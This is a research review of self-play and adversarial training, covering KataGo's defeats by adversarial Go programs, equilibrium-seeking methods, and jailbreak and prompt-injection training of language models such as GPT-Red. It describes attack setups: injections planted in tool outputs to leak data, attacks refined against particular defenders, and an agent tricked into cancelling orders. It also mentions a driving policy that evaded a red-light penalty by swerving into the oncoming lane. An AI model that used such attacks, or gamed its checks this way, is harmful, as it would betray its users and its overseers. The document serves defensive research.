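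In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its current adversary, using 256 visits. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its stored training data still included games from all of them. Forgetting therefore doesn't explain why the final KataGo lost most of its games against two other adversaries. The ninth adversary, trained against this final version, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another, which had never played the versions in between, won 81% at 512 visits.

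That second adversary used about 1,400 GPU-days of computation (a GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor), roughly a fifth of the 6,600 or so used by the defence's nine rounds. The adversary used only 5% as much computation as its victim did in total, but that total consists mostly of ordinary training before the nine rounds began.

The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in general. The hardened version lost 66% of games to the 2022 network it started from when both used 4,096 visits. Mixed practice had similarly weakened Gleave and colleagues' runner.

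### A network that sees the whole board

The third defence changed the learner's architecture. If convolution causes the double counting, a network that can relate distant points directly might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around such a network, a *vision transformer*, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

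The original adversary, which had never played the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A retrained version won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The retraining alone used about 70% as much computation as the transformer's whole training, but the attack showed that the weakness does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning gives a program little incentive to explore.

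Another of the transformer's weaknesses also seems to come from a lack of practice. Many older programs mishandled a complicated opening called the "flying dagger". KataGo had overcome this by training on hand-made positions, which the transformer's training did not include. In a game described on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the professional Ryan Li played the opening against the transformer, which seemed to have the old weakness.

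But adding the missing positions didn't solve the ring problem, so content can't be the whole explanation. A person would see all the ring attacks as one type of threat, because the same defence stops them. KataGo's networks seem to have learned narrower defences, each tied to the size of the ring, its place on the board or the shape of the stones inside. How a network generalises from its practice probably matters too, and both types of network generalised poorly here. None of these experiments varied only the order of training, so they provide little evidence about its effect.

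### Are such opponents too rare to matter?

KataGo has been public since 2019, and professionals use it to study. Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited these weaknesses before they did. A developer could reasonably argue that an attack will hardly ever occur if it needs a specially trained opponent and a style of play that loses to amateurs.

Rare attackers barely change an agent's average results. Suppose a program wins 99% of ordinary games, and one opponent in 1,000 uses an attack that beats it 97% of the time. Its overall win rate falls only from 99% to 98.9%, a negligible loss for someone who wants a good practice partner.

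The argument fails when opponents can choose to attack. Pelrine needed no computer during the games, and the strategy worked against programs whose networks the team had never trained against. Once somebody has published such a strategy, how often it appears depends on how much people want to win. They can also keep repeating it, as one team did against OpenAI Five. An average score can't reveal the weakness in advance, because the 0.1-point drop in the example is too small to notice.

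### Do more adversaries help?

KataGo trained against nine adversaries over nine rounds, but they had little variety because all of them attacked rings. Once an attacker can win with one method, training provides little incentive to find another, though its starting point can affect which method it learns. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started the gift adversary from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. But the adversary that won 81% against the nine-round KataGo started from the same early version and still learned a ring attack.

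Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested larger groups of opponents in two small games. They trained an agent against many opponents, each of which started from different random parameters and learned to beat the agent. Every opponent trained for as long as the agent did.

In laser tag, the attacker needed on average fewer than 15 million steps to outperform an agent that had trained for 25 million steps in ordinary self-play. It needed almost twice as many against an agent trained with 80 opponents, but training that agent took 81 times as many steps in total as ordinary self-play. The attacker eventually overtook agents trained this way too, and with longer training it did better against them than against the self-play agents, where its learning became unstable.

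In the other game, one player has to work out from the other's movements which of two landmarks is the real target. Training with two opponents made the agent much more robust, and training with sixteen worked no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this game has only a few broad strategies, whereas laser tag has many. If so, the number of opponents an agent needs depends on how many types of threat the game contains. Ring attacks in Go take many forms, so a population that covered them might have to be very large.

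The attackers must also be good enough to train against. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of walking robots, warns that an attacker rewarded only for its victim's losses may stop improving, and that the victim then overfits to a weak opponent. The researchers instead rewarded the attacker separately for making the robot fail in unsafe ways. In Go, the attackers took 18 times as much computation as the defender over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore recommend looking for ways to find varied attacks with less computation. They also suggest policy-space response oracles or other methods designed to approach an equilibrium, but did not test any of these.

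### Does more search help?

Search made every attack less successful, but by very different amounts. The original adversary beat the undefended KataGo in 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but even a large error would leave KataGo losing often. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

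Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on ten positions in which it had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. Given 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. However, those games came from an adversary that had trained only against light search. In five positions from games KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

The adversary had learned to set deeper traps. In a sample of its wins, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game when KataGo used light search, and 8.4 moves after it when KataGo used heavy search. A search that starts from a wrong judgement of the ring has to reach the capture to reveal the mistake, and each extra move requires much more computation.

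Search worked best when combined with training against adversaries. The separately trained adversary's win rate against the nine-round KataGo fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and the adversary stopped improving at that level. No adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against this version matched the original attack's 97% at 4,096 visits. The defence helped much less at low search. After 500 GPU-days, this adversary was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original one had learned to exploit the undefended network.

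### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's public training run has continued since these tests. KataGo's website announced a large and very strong new network on April 8, 2026, and the program now supports transformers. The weakness may remain despite these changes, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the first attacks succeeded, and a transformer trained by self-play had the same flaw.

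The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked, so we can't apply their win rates to the 2026 networks. Playing the old adversaries against a new network would be a weak test, because KataGo has learned to beat particular adversaries before and then lost to retrained ones. A stronger test would be to freeze the new network and train several adversaries against it, some from scratch, with at least as much computation as the earlier attacks.

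## Strong self-play without a pool of opponents, from 2022

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average to any opponent, including opponents that never appeared in training. This is a strong argument that an agent can withstand types of threat it has not practised against, even though KataGo's defeats make it look otherwise.

To prove this, suppose a game treats both players alike, and it is an equilibrium for both to use strategy S. By symmetry, each breaks even on average. If some other strategy T beat S on average, either player could gain by switching to T, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. The proof holds however the players found S. It also holds if the game favours whoever moves first, as long as the players take each role equally often. A strategy close to equilibrium is nearly as safe, because one with an exploitability of 0.05 loses at most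 0.05 points per game on average against any opponent.

A developer who can reach an equilibrium therefore doesn't need a varied pool of opponents. Reaching one is difficult because self-play against the current policy tends to cycle, and fictitious play makes only the average of all past policies hard to exploit. In 2022, two research teams published methods that make the newest policy itself converge.

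### A penalty that stops the cycle

Both methods use *regularisation*, which here means a penalty that pulls the policy towards a reference policy. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call their version *magnetic mirror descent* and the reference policy the magnet. A common magnet is the policy that picks every move with equal probability. Each update chooses the new policy that maximises

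expected score − α × KL(new policy, magnet) − (1/η) × KL(new policy, current policy).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger α strengthens the magnet, and a larger η allows a bigger step. In a game with a single decision, the new probability of each move is proportional to

[π × ρ^(αη) × e^(ηq)]^(1/(1+αη)),

where π is the move's current probability, ρ is its probability under the magnet, and q is its average score against the current opponent.

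Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself chooses rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Against that copy, rock scores 0 on average, paper 0.4 and scissors −0.4. Let α = η = 1, with a magnet that gives all three moves equal probability. Multiplying each move's probability by e^q gives 0.600, 0.298 and 0.134. The magnet's factor is the same for every move, so it cancels out. The exponent is one half, so the next step is to take square roots, which are 0.775, 0.546 and 0.366. Dividing by their sum gives 46% rock, 32% paper and 22% scissors. Without the magnet (α = 0), there is no square root, and the result is 58%, 29% and 13%.

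| Updates | Rock, paper, scissors with magnet | Ideal opponent's gain | Rock, paper, scissors without magnet | Ideal opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.40 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 46%, 32%, 22% | 0.24 | 58%, 29%, 13% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 33%, 38%, 29% | 0.04 | 32%, 60%, 8% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 32%, 35%, 33% | 0.03 | 9%, 74%, 17% | 0.64 |

Without the magnet, the agent overshoots and ends up playing mostly paper. Close to the even mix, each update without the magnet moves the policy about 15% further from it, so the policy spirals outwards. With the magnet, each update cuts the distance by about 42%. After five updates, an opponent that always plays scissors gains almost nothing against the agent with the magnet, even though the agent has never met such an opponent.

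The even mix happens to be this game's equilibrium, so the magnet pulls the policy toward the equilibrium. In the variant where a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium is half paper. There, the method with α = 1 would settle at about 37% rock, 39% paper and 24% scissors, and an ideal opponent would gain 0.13 per round. With α = 0.1 the gain falls to about 0.03, but the proof of convergence then requires smaller steps, so learning is slower. Sokota and colleagues therefore tried weakening the penalty during training and, separately, making the magnet follow the policy with a delay. In small test games, both did about as well as counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving games such as poker.

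For games with many decisions, their proof covers only a version of the method that treats each player's plan for the whole game as one object. The version used with neural networks updates each decision separately. It converged in the experiments, but they did not prove that it would. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, proved a related result for a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly towards higher reward. The guarantee applies to the best policy reached during training, which may not be the last one.

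### DeepNash

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepMind's program DeepNash by self-play with a moving reference policy. Training repeats three steps:

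1. Change the rewards so that a player pays for favouring a move more than the reference policy does, and the opponent receives the payment.
2. Train until both players' policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Both reference policies start at 99.9% heads. After the first round of training, one player shows heads 90% of the time and the other 26%. The same equations give 47% and 39% after the second round and 48% and 50% after the third, close to the equilibrium of 50% each.

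The 2022 paper on the Stratego program DeepNash calls training against past versions of an agent one of several "helpful tricks" that lack theoretical foundations and are hard to tune. DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight other Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against. It also won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the website Gravon.

DeepNash's results against humans are less impressive than they look. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left Gravon by then. Those who remained didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could reuse. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it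 faced. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion, also looked for weaknesses in successive versions, and the developers used what he found to improve the program, so they didn't rely on self-play alone to find its faults.

### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, which also trains by self-play without a pool. It starts with strong regularisation and large updates and reduces both over time. When the researchers reduced the regularisation too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its *entropy* (a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices) collapsed. The program could then learn little more and was often easy to exploit.

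Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom another veteran player calls the best Stratego player ever. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to find a weakness, and earned money for each win or draw. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then won only 2 of 40 games against Ataraxos. These tests were much harder than DeepNash's games on Gravon because the opponents could reuse any strategy that worked.

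Training took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion games, at an estimated cost of $3 million to $4.5 million. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer works.

Even so, Ataraxos can overfit to its own style. Before each move, it samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces and plays out continuations, using its own network to choose moves for both sides. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the network's usual choices, the rating fell to 1,733. They attribute the drop to the search exploiting habits of the network that other opponents don't share.

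Stratego may also suit self-play better than Go does. Playing Stratego well requires a lot of randomness, and DeepNash can produce billions of different starting arrangements. Like the dice in backgammon, this randomness exposes the agent to many kinds of position while both sides play well. Go has no hidden information, so a strong program has little reason to vary its moves.

### Measuring exploitability exactly

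A person can test only a few dozen lines of attack, and Perolat and colleagues say that computing an ideal opponent for Stratego is infeasible. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) therefore used five smaller games, for which they could calculate exploitability exactly in under two minutes. The games were a form of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Exploitability is a stricter test than any held-out opponent because it covers every possible opponent.

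They compared three policy-gradient methods trained by current-policy self-play (PPO, its close relative PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four more specialised methods. The specialised methods included neural fictitious self-play, policy-space response oracles and DeepNash's algorithm. They tested each method with 50 combinations of settings per game, running each combination three times. They then ran the best five combinations ten more times with new random seeds, for about 7,000 runs in all.

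None of the specialised methods beat the three simple ones. Neural fictitious self-play and DeepNash's algorithm matched them in a few cases but were usually more exploitable. Policy-space response oracles did poorly in most games, although some runs reached an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex.

This is the best evidence that an agent can do without a pool in two-player games, but it has limits that Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only the original form of policy-space response oracles, which has dozens of variants. Every run stopped after 10 million steps, when exploitability generally still seemed to be falling. Stopping then may particularly disadvantage a method that trains a new policy for each addition to its pool.

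In the 2022 experiments of Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, PPO with its default settings did not reliably become less exploitable with more training. When Rudolph and colleagues gave PPO a larger reward for entropy and tuned its other settings, it was among the best methods. A collapse under one group of settings, such as the one in Territory Paint Wars, is therefore weak evidence that self-play needs a pool of opponents.

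### Threats that a large game hides

Regularisation deals with cycling, but it doesn't ensure that training covers every important position. The convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent assumes that the learner is given the average score of every move. A neural network has to estimate those scores from the games played in training. Suppose a trap takes ten moves, each of which the policy plays 1% of the time. The sequence would come up once in 10²⁰ games, and Ataraxos trained on fewer than 10⁹. The network's defence would then depend on how well it generalised from other positions.

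KataGo's ring problem is a weakness of this kind. The program beat professionals while still very far from an equilibrium. The tests of Ataraxos used people and existing programs as opponents, and they might not find such a weakness if Ataraxos has one.

A safe strategy may also win less from weak opponents, as Lanctot and colleagues' results in Leduc poker suggested. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players, and let it remember earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.0 big blind per hand from flawed players, compared with 0.5 for an agent trained only in a league of its own past versions. It did about as well against flawed players it had not met in training. It won only about half as much with its memory switched off, so the varied opponents only partly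 explain its success.

### More than two players

With three or more players, or when players' interests partly coincide, the guarantee generally fails. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, MacQueen and Wright give an example in which two players each score a point if they make the same choice. One pair learns in self-play to choose *a*, and another learns to choose *b*. Both pairs are at an equilibrium, but a player from one pair scores nothing when playing with a player from the other.

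Their second example has three players. Players 1 and 2 can attack each other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 attacking each other while player 0 relaxes is an equilibrium, because if only one of them switches to attacking player 0, it gains from player 0 exactly what it loses to the other attacker. If both switch, both gain and player 0 loses to each of them. Self-play could therefore teach player 0 to relax, and it could then lose to new opponents who both attack it.

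Self-play sometimes works well anyway. Programs based on it have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright's experiments suggest that self-play in poker leads to a part of the game that behaves much like a set of two-player contests, for which they can prove a weaker guarantee.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* studies a four-player card game, where an average player wins 25% of the time. The table shows how often PPO agents won against three copies of each scripted player. "Random" picks legal moves at random, "Greedy" plays its weakest legal cards, and "Smart" follows a more careful set of rules.

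| Opponents in training | Entropy reward | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Yes | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Past checkpoints | Yes | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | Yes | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Current policy | No | 85.4% | 58.2% | 37.1% |

Training against the current policy also had a small lead over training against past checkpoints with a second learning algorithm. But each row comes from one training run and 1,000 games per opponent, so chance could explain any single gap between the first two rows. Adding the entropy reward made at least about twice as much difference as replacing past checkpoints with the current policy. Without that reward, the agent often gave its favourite move a probability above 90%, even when the choice was unclear. Training lasted only 320,000 games, and according to the study, a longer run might favour the pool. Testing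 against scripted players also can't measure how exploitable the agents are.

### Driving and its supplied variety

The largest test outside games is in driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, using 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. They report that the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents and set records on three benchmarks, one sign that it could cope with traffic it had not trained with.

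The equilibrium guarantee can't explain this success. As *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes, driving involves many agents and probably isn't zero-sum, since everyone wants to avoid a crash. A better explanation may be that the designers built in a lot of variety. One policy controlled all the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, but it received extra inputs that changed its behaviour. In their own version of the system, described in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give each simulated driver random weights for collisions, red lights, comfort and other goals, so one copy avoids collisions above all else while another largely ignores them. Gigaflow also varied how vehicles steered and accelerated.

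The variety had limits. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that all the maps were synthetic, and *SHRED* (2026) adds that even pedestrians followed the same bicycle-like motion model as cars. Still, the driving study is evidence that self-play can work without stored opponents, though it doesn't show that varied opponents are unnecessary.

Sisask and colleagues trained on a map of Tartu in Estonia, and their policies scored between 17 and 30 on three benchmarks where Gigaflow's scored between 92 and 99. Most of the failures they traced had little to do with the choice of opponents. In about 16% of the red-light violations they checked, the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane, where the simulated stop line did not reach. Most of the others arose because the benchmark defined a violation differently from the training simulator. The policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA,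 the simulator used for the benchmarks, unless the researchers varied each vehicle's steering and acceleration by up to 10%.

*DriveZero* (2026) raises the question of whether self-play is necessary. A policy that controlled up to ten other vehicles as well as its own trained for twice as many updates as one that controlled a single car in mixed traffic, but did only about as well. Self-play also can't teach a policy the habits of human drivers if no humans take part. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that such policies can behave unpredictably around people, so it rewards the policy for driving as a model of human drivers would.

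## Language models trained against attackers and themselves, from 2022

A language model's opponent can write almost anything, unlike an opponent in a board game or a driving simulator, where the rules limit what it can do. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions from people who have no authority to give them. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something it should refuse. A *prompt injection* gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's, often through material the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. *Red teaming* is the deliberate search for such failures.

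### Attacks as training data

Developers can train a language model against attacks by showing it examples from people or another language model and rewarding it for resisting them. Wallace and colleagues write that models quickly overfit to fixed sets of attacks because the sets are small. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found attack success rates near zero.

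Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, compared fixed attacks with attacks that change during training. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of attacks and another by self-play, in which the model wrote attacks and then answered them. The first copy soon resisted nearly all its training attacks but did worse on attacks from outside that set. The table shows how often attacks in four benchmarks succeeded.

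| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 9.4% | 5.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 51.4% | 27.2% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.3% | 4.6% |

Both copies became much worse at ordinary conversation. When the researchers mixed in conversational training to fix this, self-play still led on three of the benchmarks but no longer led on DAN. Self-play also produced about 50% more training examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

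Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to write test cases, with a classifier supplying the reward. A penalty kept the attacker close to a reference policy. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, also rewarded their attacker for writing prompts that differed from one another. When they removed this reward, the attacker produced only a very narrow set of prompts.

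### GPT-Red's training loop

In July 2026 OpenAI described GPT-Red, a language model it trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and defenders together in a seven-step loop.

1. The system picks a task, such as a web search, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place for the attack, usually the output of one of the defender's tools, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data.
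3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises. Only its final version counts.
4. Automatic checks give a reward of zero to any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider could not reach.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
6. The system rewards the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and finished its original task.
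7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The last condition in step 6 stops the defender from winning by refusing to do anything. It also means that the two rewards aren't always opposite. If the defender ignores the attack but fails its task, both sides may earn nothing. The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent applies to two-player zero-sum games, so it may not hold here.

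Step 3 lets the attacker fit its attack to a particular defender. Wallace and colleagues tested this with an attacker that did not learn. Successive revisions of an attack succeeded more often than the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

Much of the variety in training came from the tasks. OpenAI converted its existing training tasks for browsing, email, coding and other work into settings for attacks, so the attacker practised on much of the work the defenders normally do. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a suite of OpenAI's earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

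### One defender or many

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. To prevent this, the researchers added defenders that were robust to different attacks, which gave the attacker an incentive to look for each one's particular weakness.

A small calculation shows why the defenders have to differ. Suppose attack A succeeds 80% of the time against defender 1 and 5% against defender 2, while attack B succeeds 30% of the time against defender 1 and 60% against defender 2. An attacker that meets only defender 1 should always use A. If it meets both equally often, A alone succeeds 42.5% of the time and B alone 45%, but choosing the better attack for each defender succeeds 70% of the time, so the attacker gains if it keeps both attacks and learns which defender it faces. If A succeeded 80% of the time against both defenders, adding the second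 would give the attacker no reason to keep B.

Wallace and colleagues also trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so the attacker had tailored its attacks to each defender. Because the defenders were frozen, the variety came from differences between them, not from their adapting to the attacker. The test did not include an attacker trained against only one defender, so it doesn't measure how much variety the other eight added. The researchers also observed the collapse with a single defender but did not publish figures for it.

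Attackers that trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender. They did worse against held-out defenders and were more likely to collapse onto one style. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for this either. When the attacker and defender trained together, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every saved version of the defender, including the oldest. The attacker therefore showed little sign of forgetting, at least on the one kind of task tested.

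Simple attacks appeared early in training, and some of the stronger and more complex classes of attack emerged only later. The defender therefore naturally faced easier attacks before harder ones, but nobody tested whether this order mattered. One way to test it would be to save all the attacks from a run and train a second defender on them in random order.

Defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a frozen attacker, whether or not the frozen attacker could revise its attacks. A learning attacker is probably stronger, more varied and better timed, so the comparison can't show which of these helped.

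### Tests of GPT-5.6

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by GPT-Red, alongside its ordinary tasks. Wallace and colleagues tested it in several ways.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| The strongest half of GPT-Red's attacks, after training on the weaker half; one held-out dataset from each domain; the whole domain of agentic coding | Resisted more than 50% in every test and 89% in the best |
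| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | Resisted all of them |
| "Fake chain-of-thought" attacks, one of the more complex classes | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The first row is the best evidence that robustness carried over to unfamiliar situations, because the model's training against these attacks did not include agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs programs. But in the worst case, nearly half the attacks in these tests still worked. The tests were demanding because the researchers had selected attacks that succeeded against earlier models.

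The perfect score against human attacks is weaker evidence than the result below 4%, because people had written those attacks for other models, and Nasr and colleagues found such fixed sets misleading. GPT-Red could test and revise its new attacks against GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red did not train further against the finished model. KataGo beat known adversaries and then lost to retrained ones, so a stricter test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train new attackers against it.

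OpenAI built the attacker, the defender and most of the tests, and it sells the defender. An outside group with similar access could check the results. GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.1 differ in more than their exposure to GPT-Red, so comparing them leaves the cause unclear. A second GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks would have settled this, but Wallace and colleagues don't report one.

The attacker's skill transferred well. GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in the competition's scenarios more often than the human competitors had. After practising on a simulation, it also achieved all three of its goals against a working vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, including cancelling another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and attacks spread over several messages.

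### Joint training outside OpenAI

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also found that training against a frozen defender narrows the attacker's range of tactics. They sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, was 1.9 with the frozen defender and 4.6 in self-play.

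In their game, the attacker rewrites a given request, which may be harmful or harmless. It wins if the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less. Since the defender can always refuse, it scores at least zero on average at equilibrium. Because the game is two-player and zero-sum, no prompt can then bring its score below zero. "Safe" here means safe according to the scoring model, and real training at best approaches an equilibrium.

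The defenders also improved against three automated attack methods they had not trained with. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, a method that refines a single message succeeded 10.8% of the time, down from 21.8%. A method that attacks over several messages still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%. This may be another case where training left out a type of threat, since the training game had only one message and one reply. However, the multi-message method also used a stronger model to plan its attacks.

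The variety of attacks also depended on whether the model reasoned privately before writing an attack or a reply, as it did in most runs. Without this step, self-play produced less varied attacks than any other method in the comparison, yet the resulting defender was about as robust. Attacks succeeded against it 4.7% of the time on WildGuardTest and 30.8% on WildJailbreak, compared with 5.4% and 27.2% for the version that reasoned. More varied attacks, at least as these researchers measured variety, therefore don't guarantee a better defender.

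### Why success narrows an attacker

Joint training can make attacks less varied. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained attackers and defenders in multi-turn conversations and reported that their attackers became less varied. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect in three runs with other models. After 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender, the average difference in meaning between attacks with the same goal had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times that of an untrained attacker. Meanwhile, the share of goals the attacker achieved at the first attempt against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

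In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) changed one part of the red-teaming loop at a time to find what reduced attacker diversity.

| Run | Variety after 12 attacker updates | Variety after 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Learning defender, attacker learns at half speed | 0.995 | 0.705 |

A learning defender delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it. Slower learning seemed to delay it further, though that attacker was also less successful, so it may just have been at an earlier stage. Each row is a single run. The first two runs already differed before either defender had changed, so chance may explain part of the gap at 12 updates.

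The likely source is the attacker's reward. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each goal, and each attack gets a score of

(r − average r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely and attacks with negative scores less likely. Suppose eight of the 16 attacks belong to class A, and four of them succeed, while eight belong to class B, and two succeed. The average of r is 0.375 and its standard deviation about 0.48, so a success scores about +1.29 and a failure about −0.77. The average score is then +0.26 for class A and −0.26 for class B. Training discourages B, although it works a quarter of the time, because A works more often.

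Tava's records show the same pattern. Late in the run with a learning defender, most attacks began with the same few words. Attacks that began differently still succeeded about half the time, but between updates 17 and 21 their average scores were between −0.12 and −0.18. Successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general from the first update onwards, and new attacks that resembled earlier successes worked about 10 to 15 percentage points more often. The reward did not encourage variety, which may explain the pattern, but this is unproved because Tava did not test a different reward.

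Tava used a single defender at a time, as did Liu, Jiang and colleagues, but only Tava's attackers became less varied in joint training. One difference is how fast the defender learned. Tava's defender made a small update after every second attacker update, while in Liu, Jiang and colleagues' self-play the same network played both roles and changed with every update. The two groups also measured variety differently and gave their attackers different instructions. Neither group tried OpenAI's remedy of using several defenders with different weaknesses.

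### Self-play on games to improve reasoning

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also trained language models against themselves, but on ordinary games, to improve their general reasoning. The games were tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. The same network played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge, none of which involved the games. The table gives average scores, with the middle column showing models that imitated 25,000 games by a stronger model.

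| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The gains carried over to tasks outside the training, but they were large only for the first three models, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. The last two, which had been, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may have taught the first three some of what instruction tuning would have taught them.

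Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. When the opponent was another language model, either Mistral Small 3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the learner improved at first and then levelled off, and it gained less on the reasoning benchmarks than it did with self-play. The learner won none of its games against Gemini at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. In self-play, its win rate against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53%.

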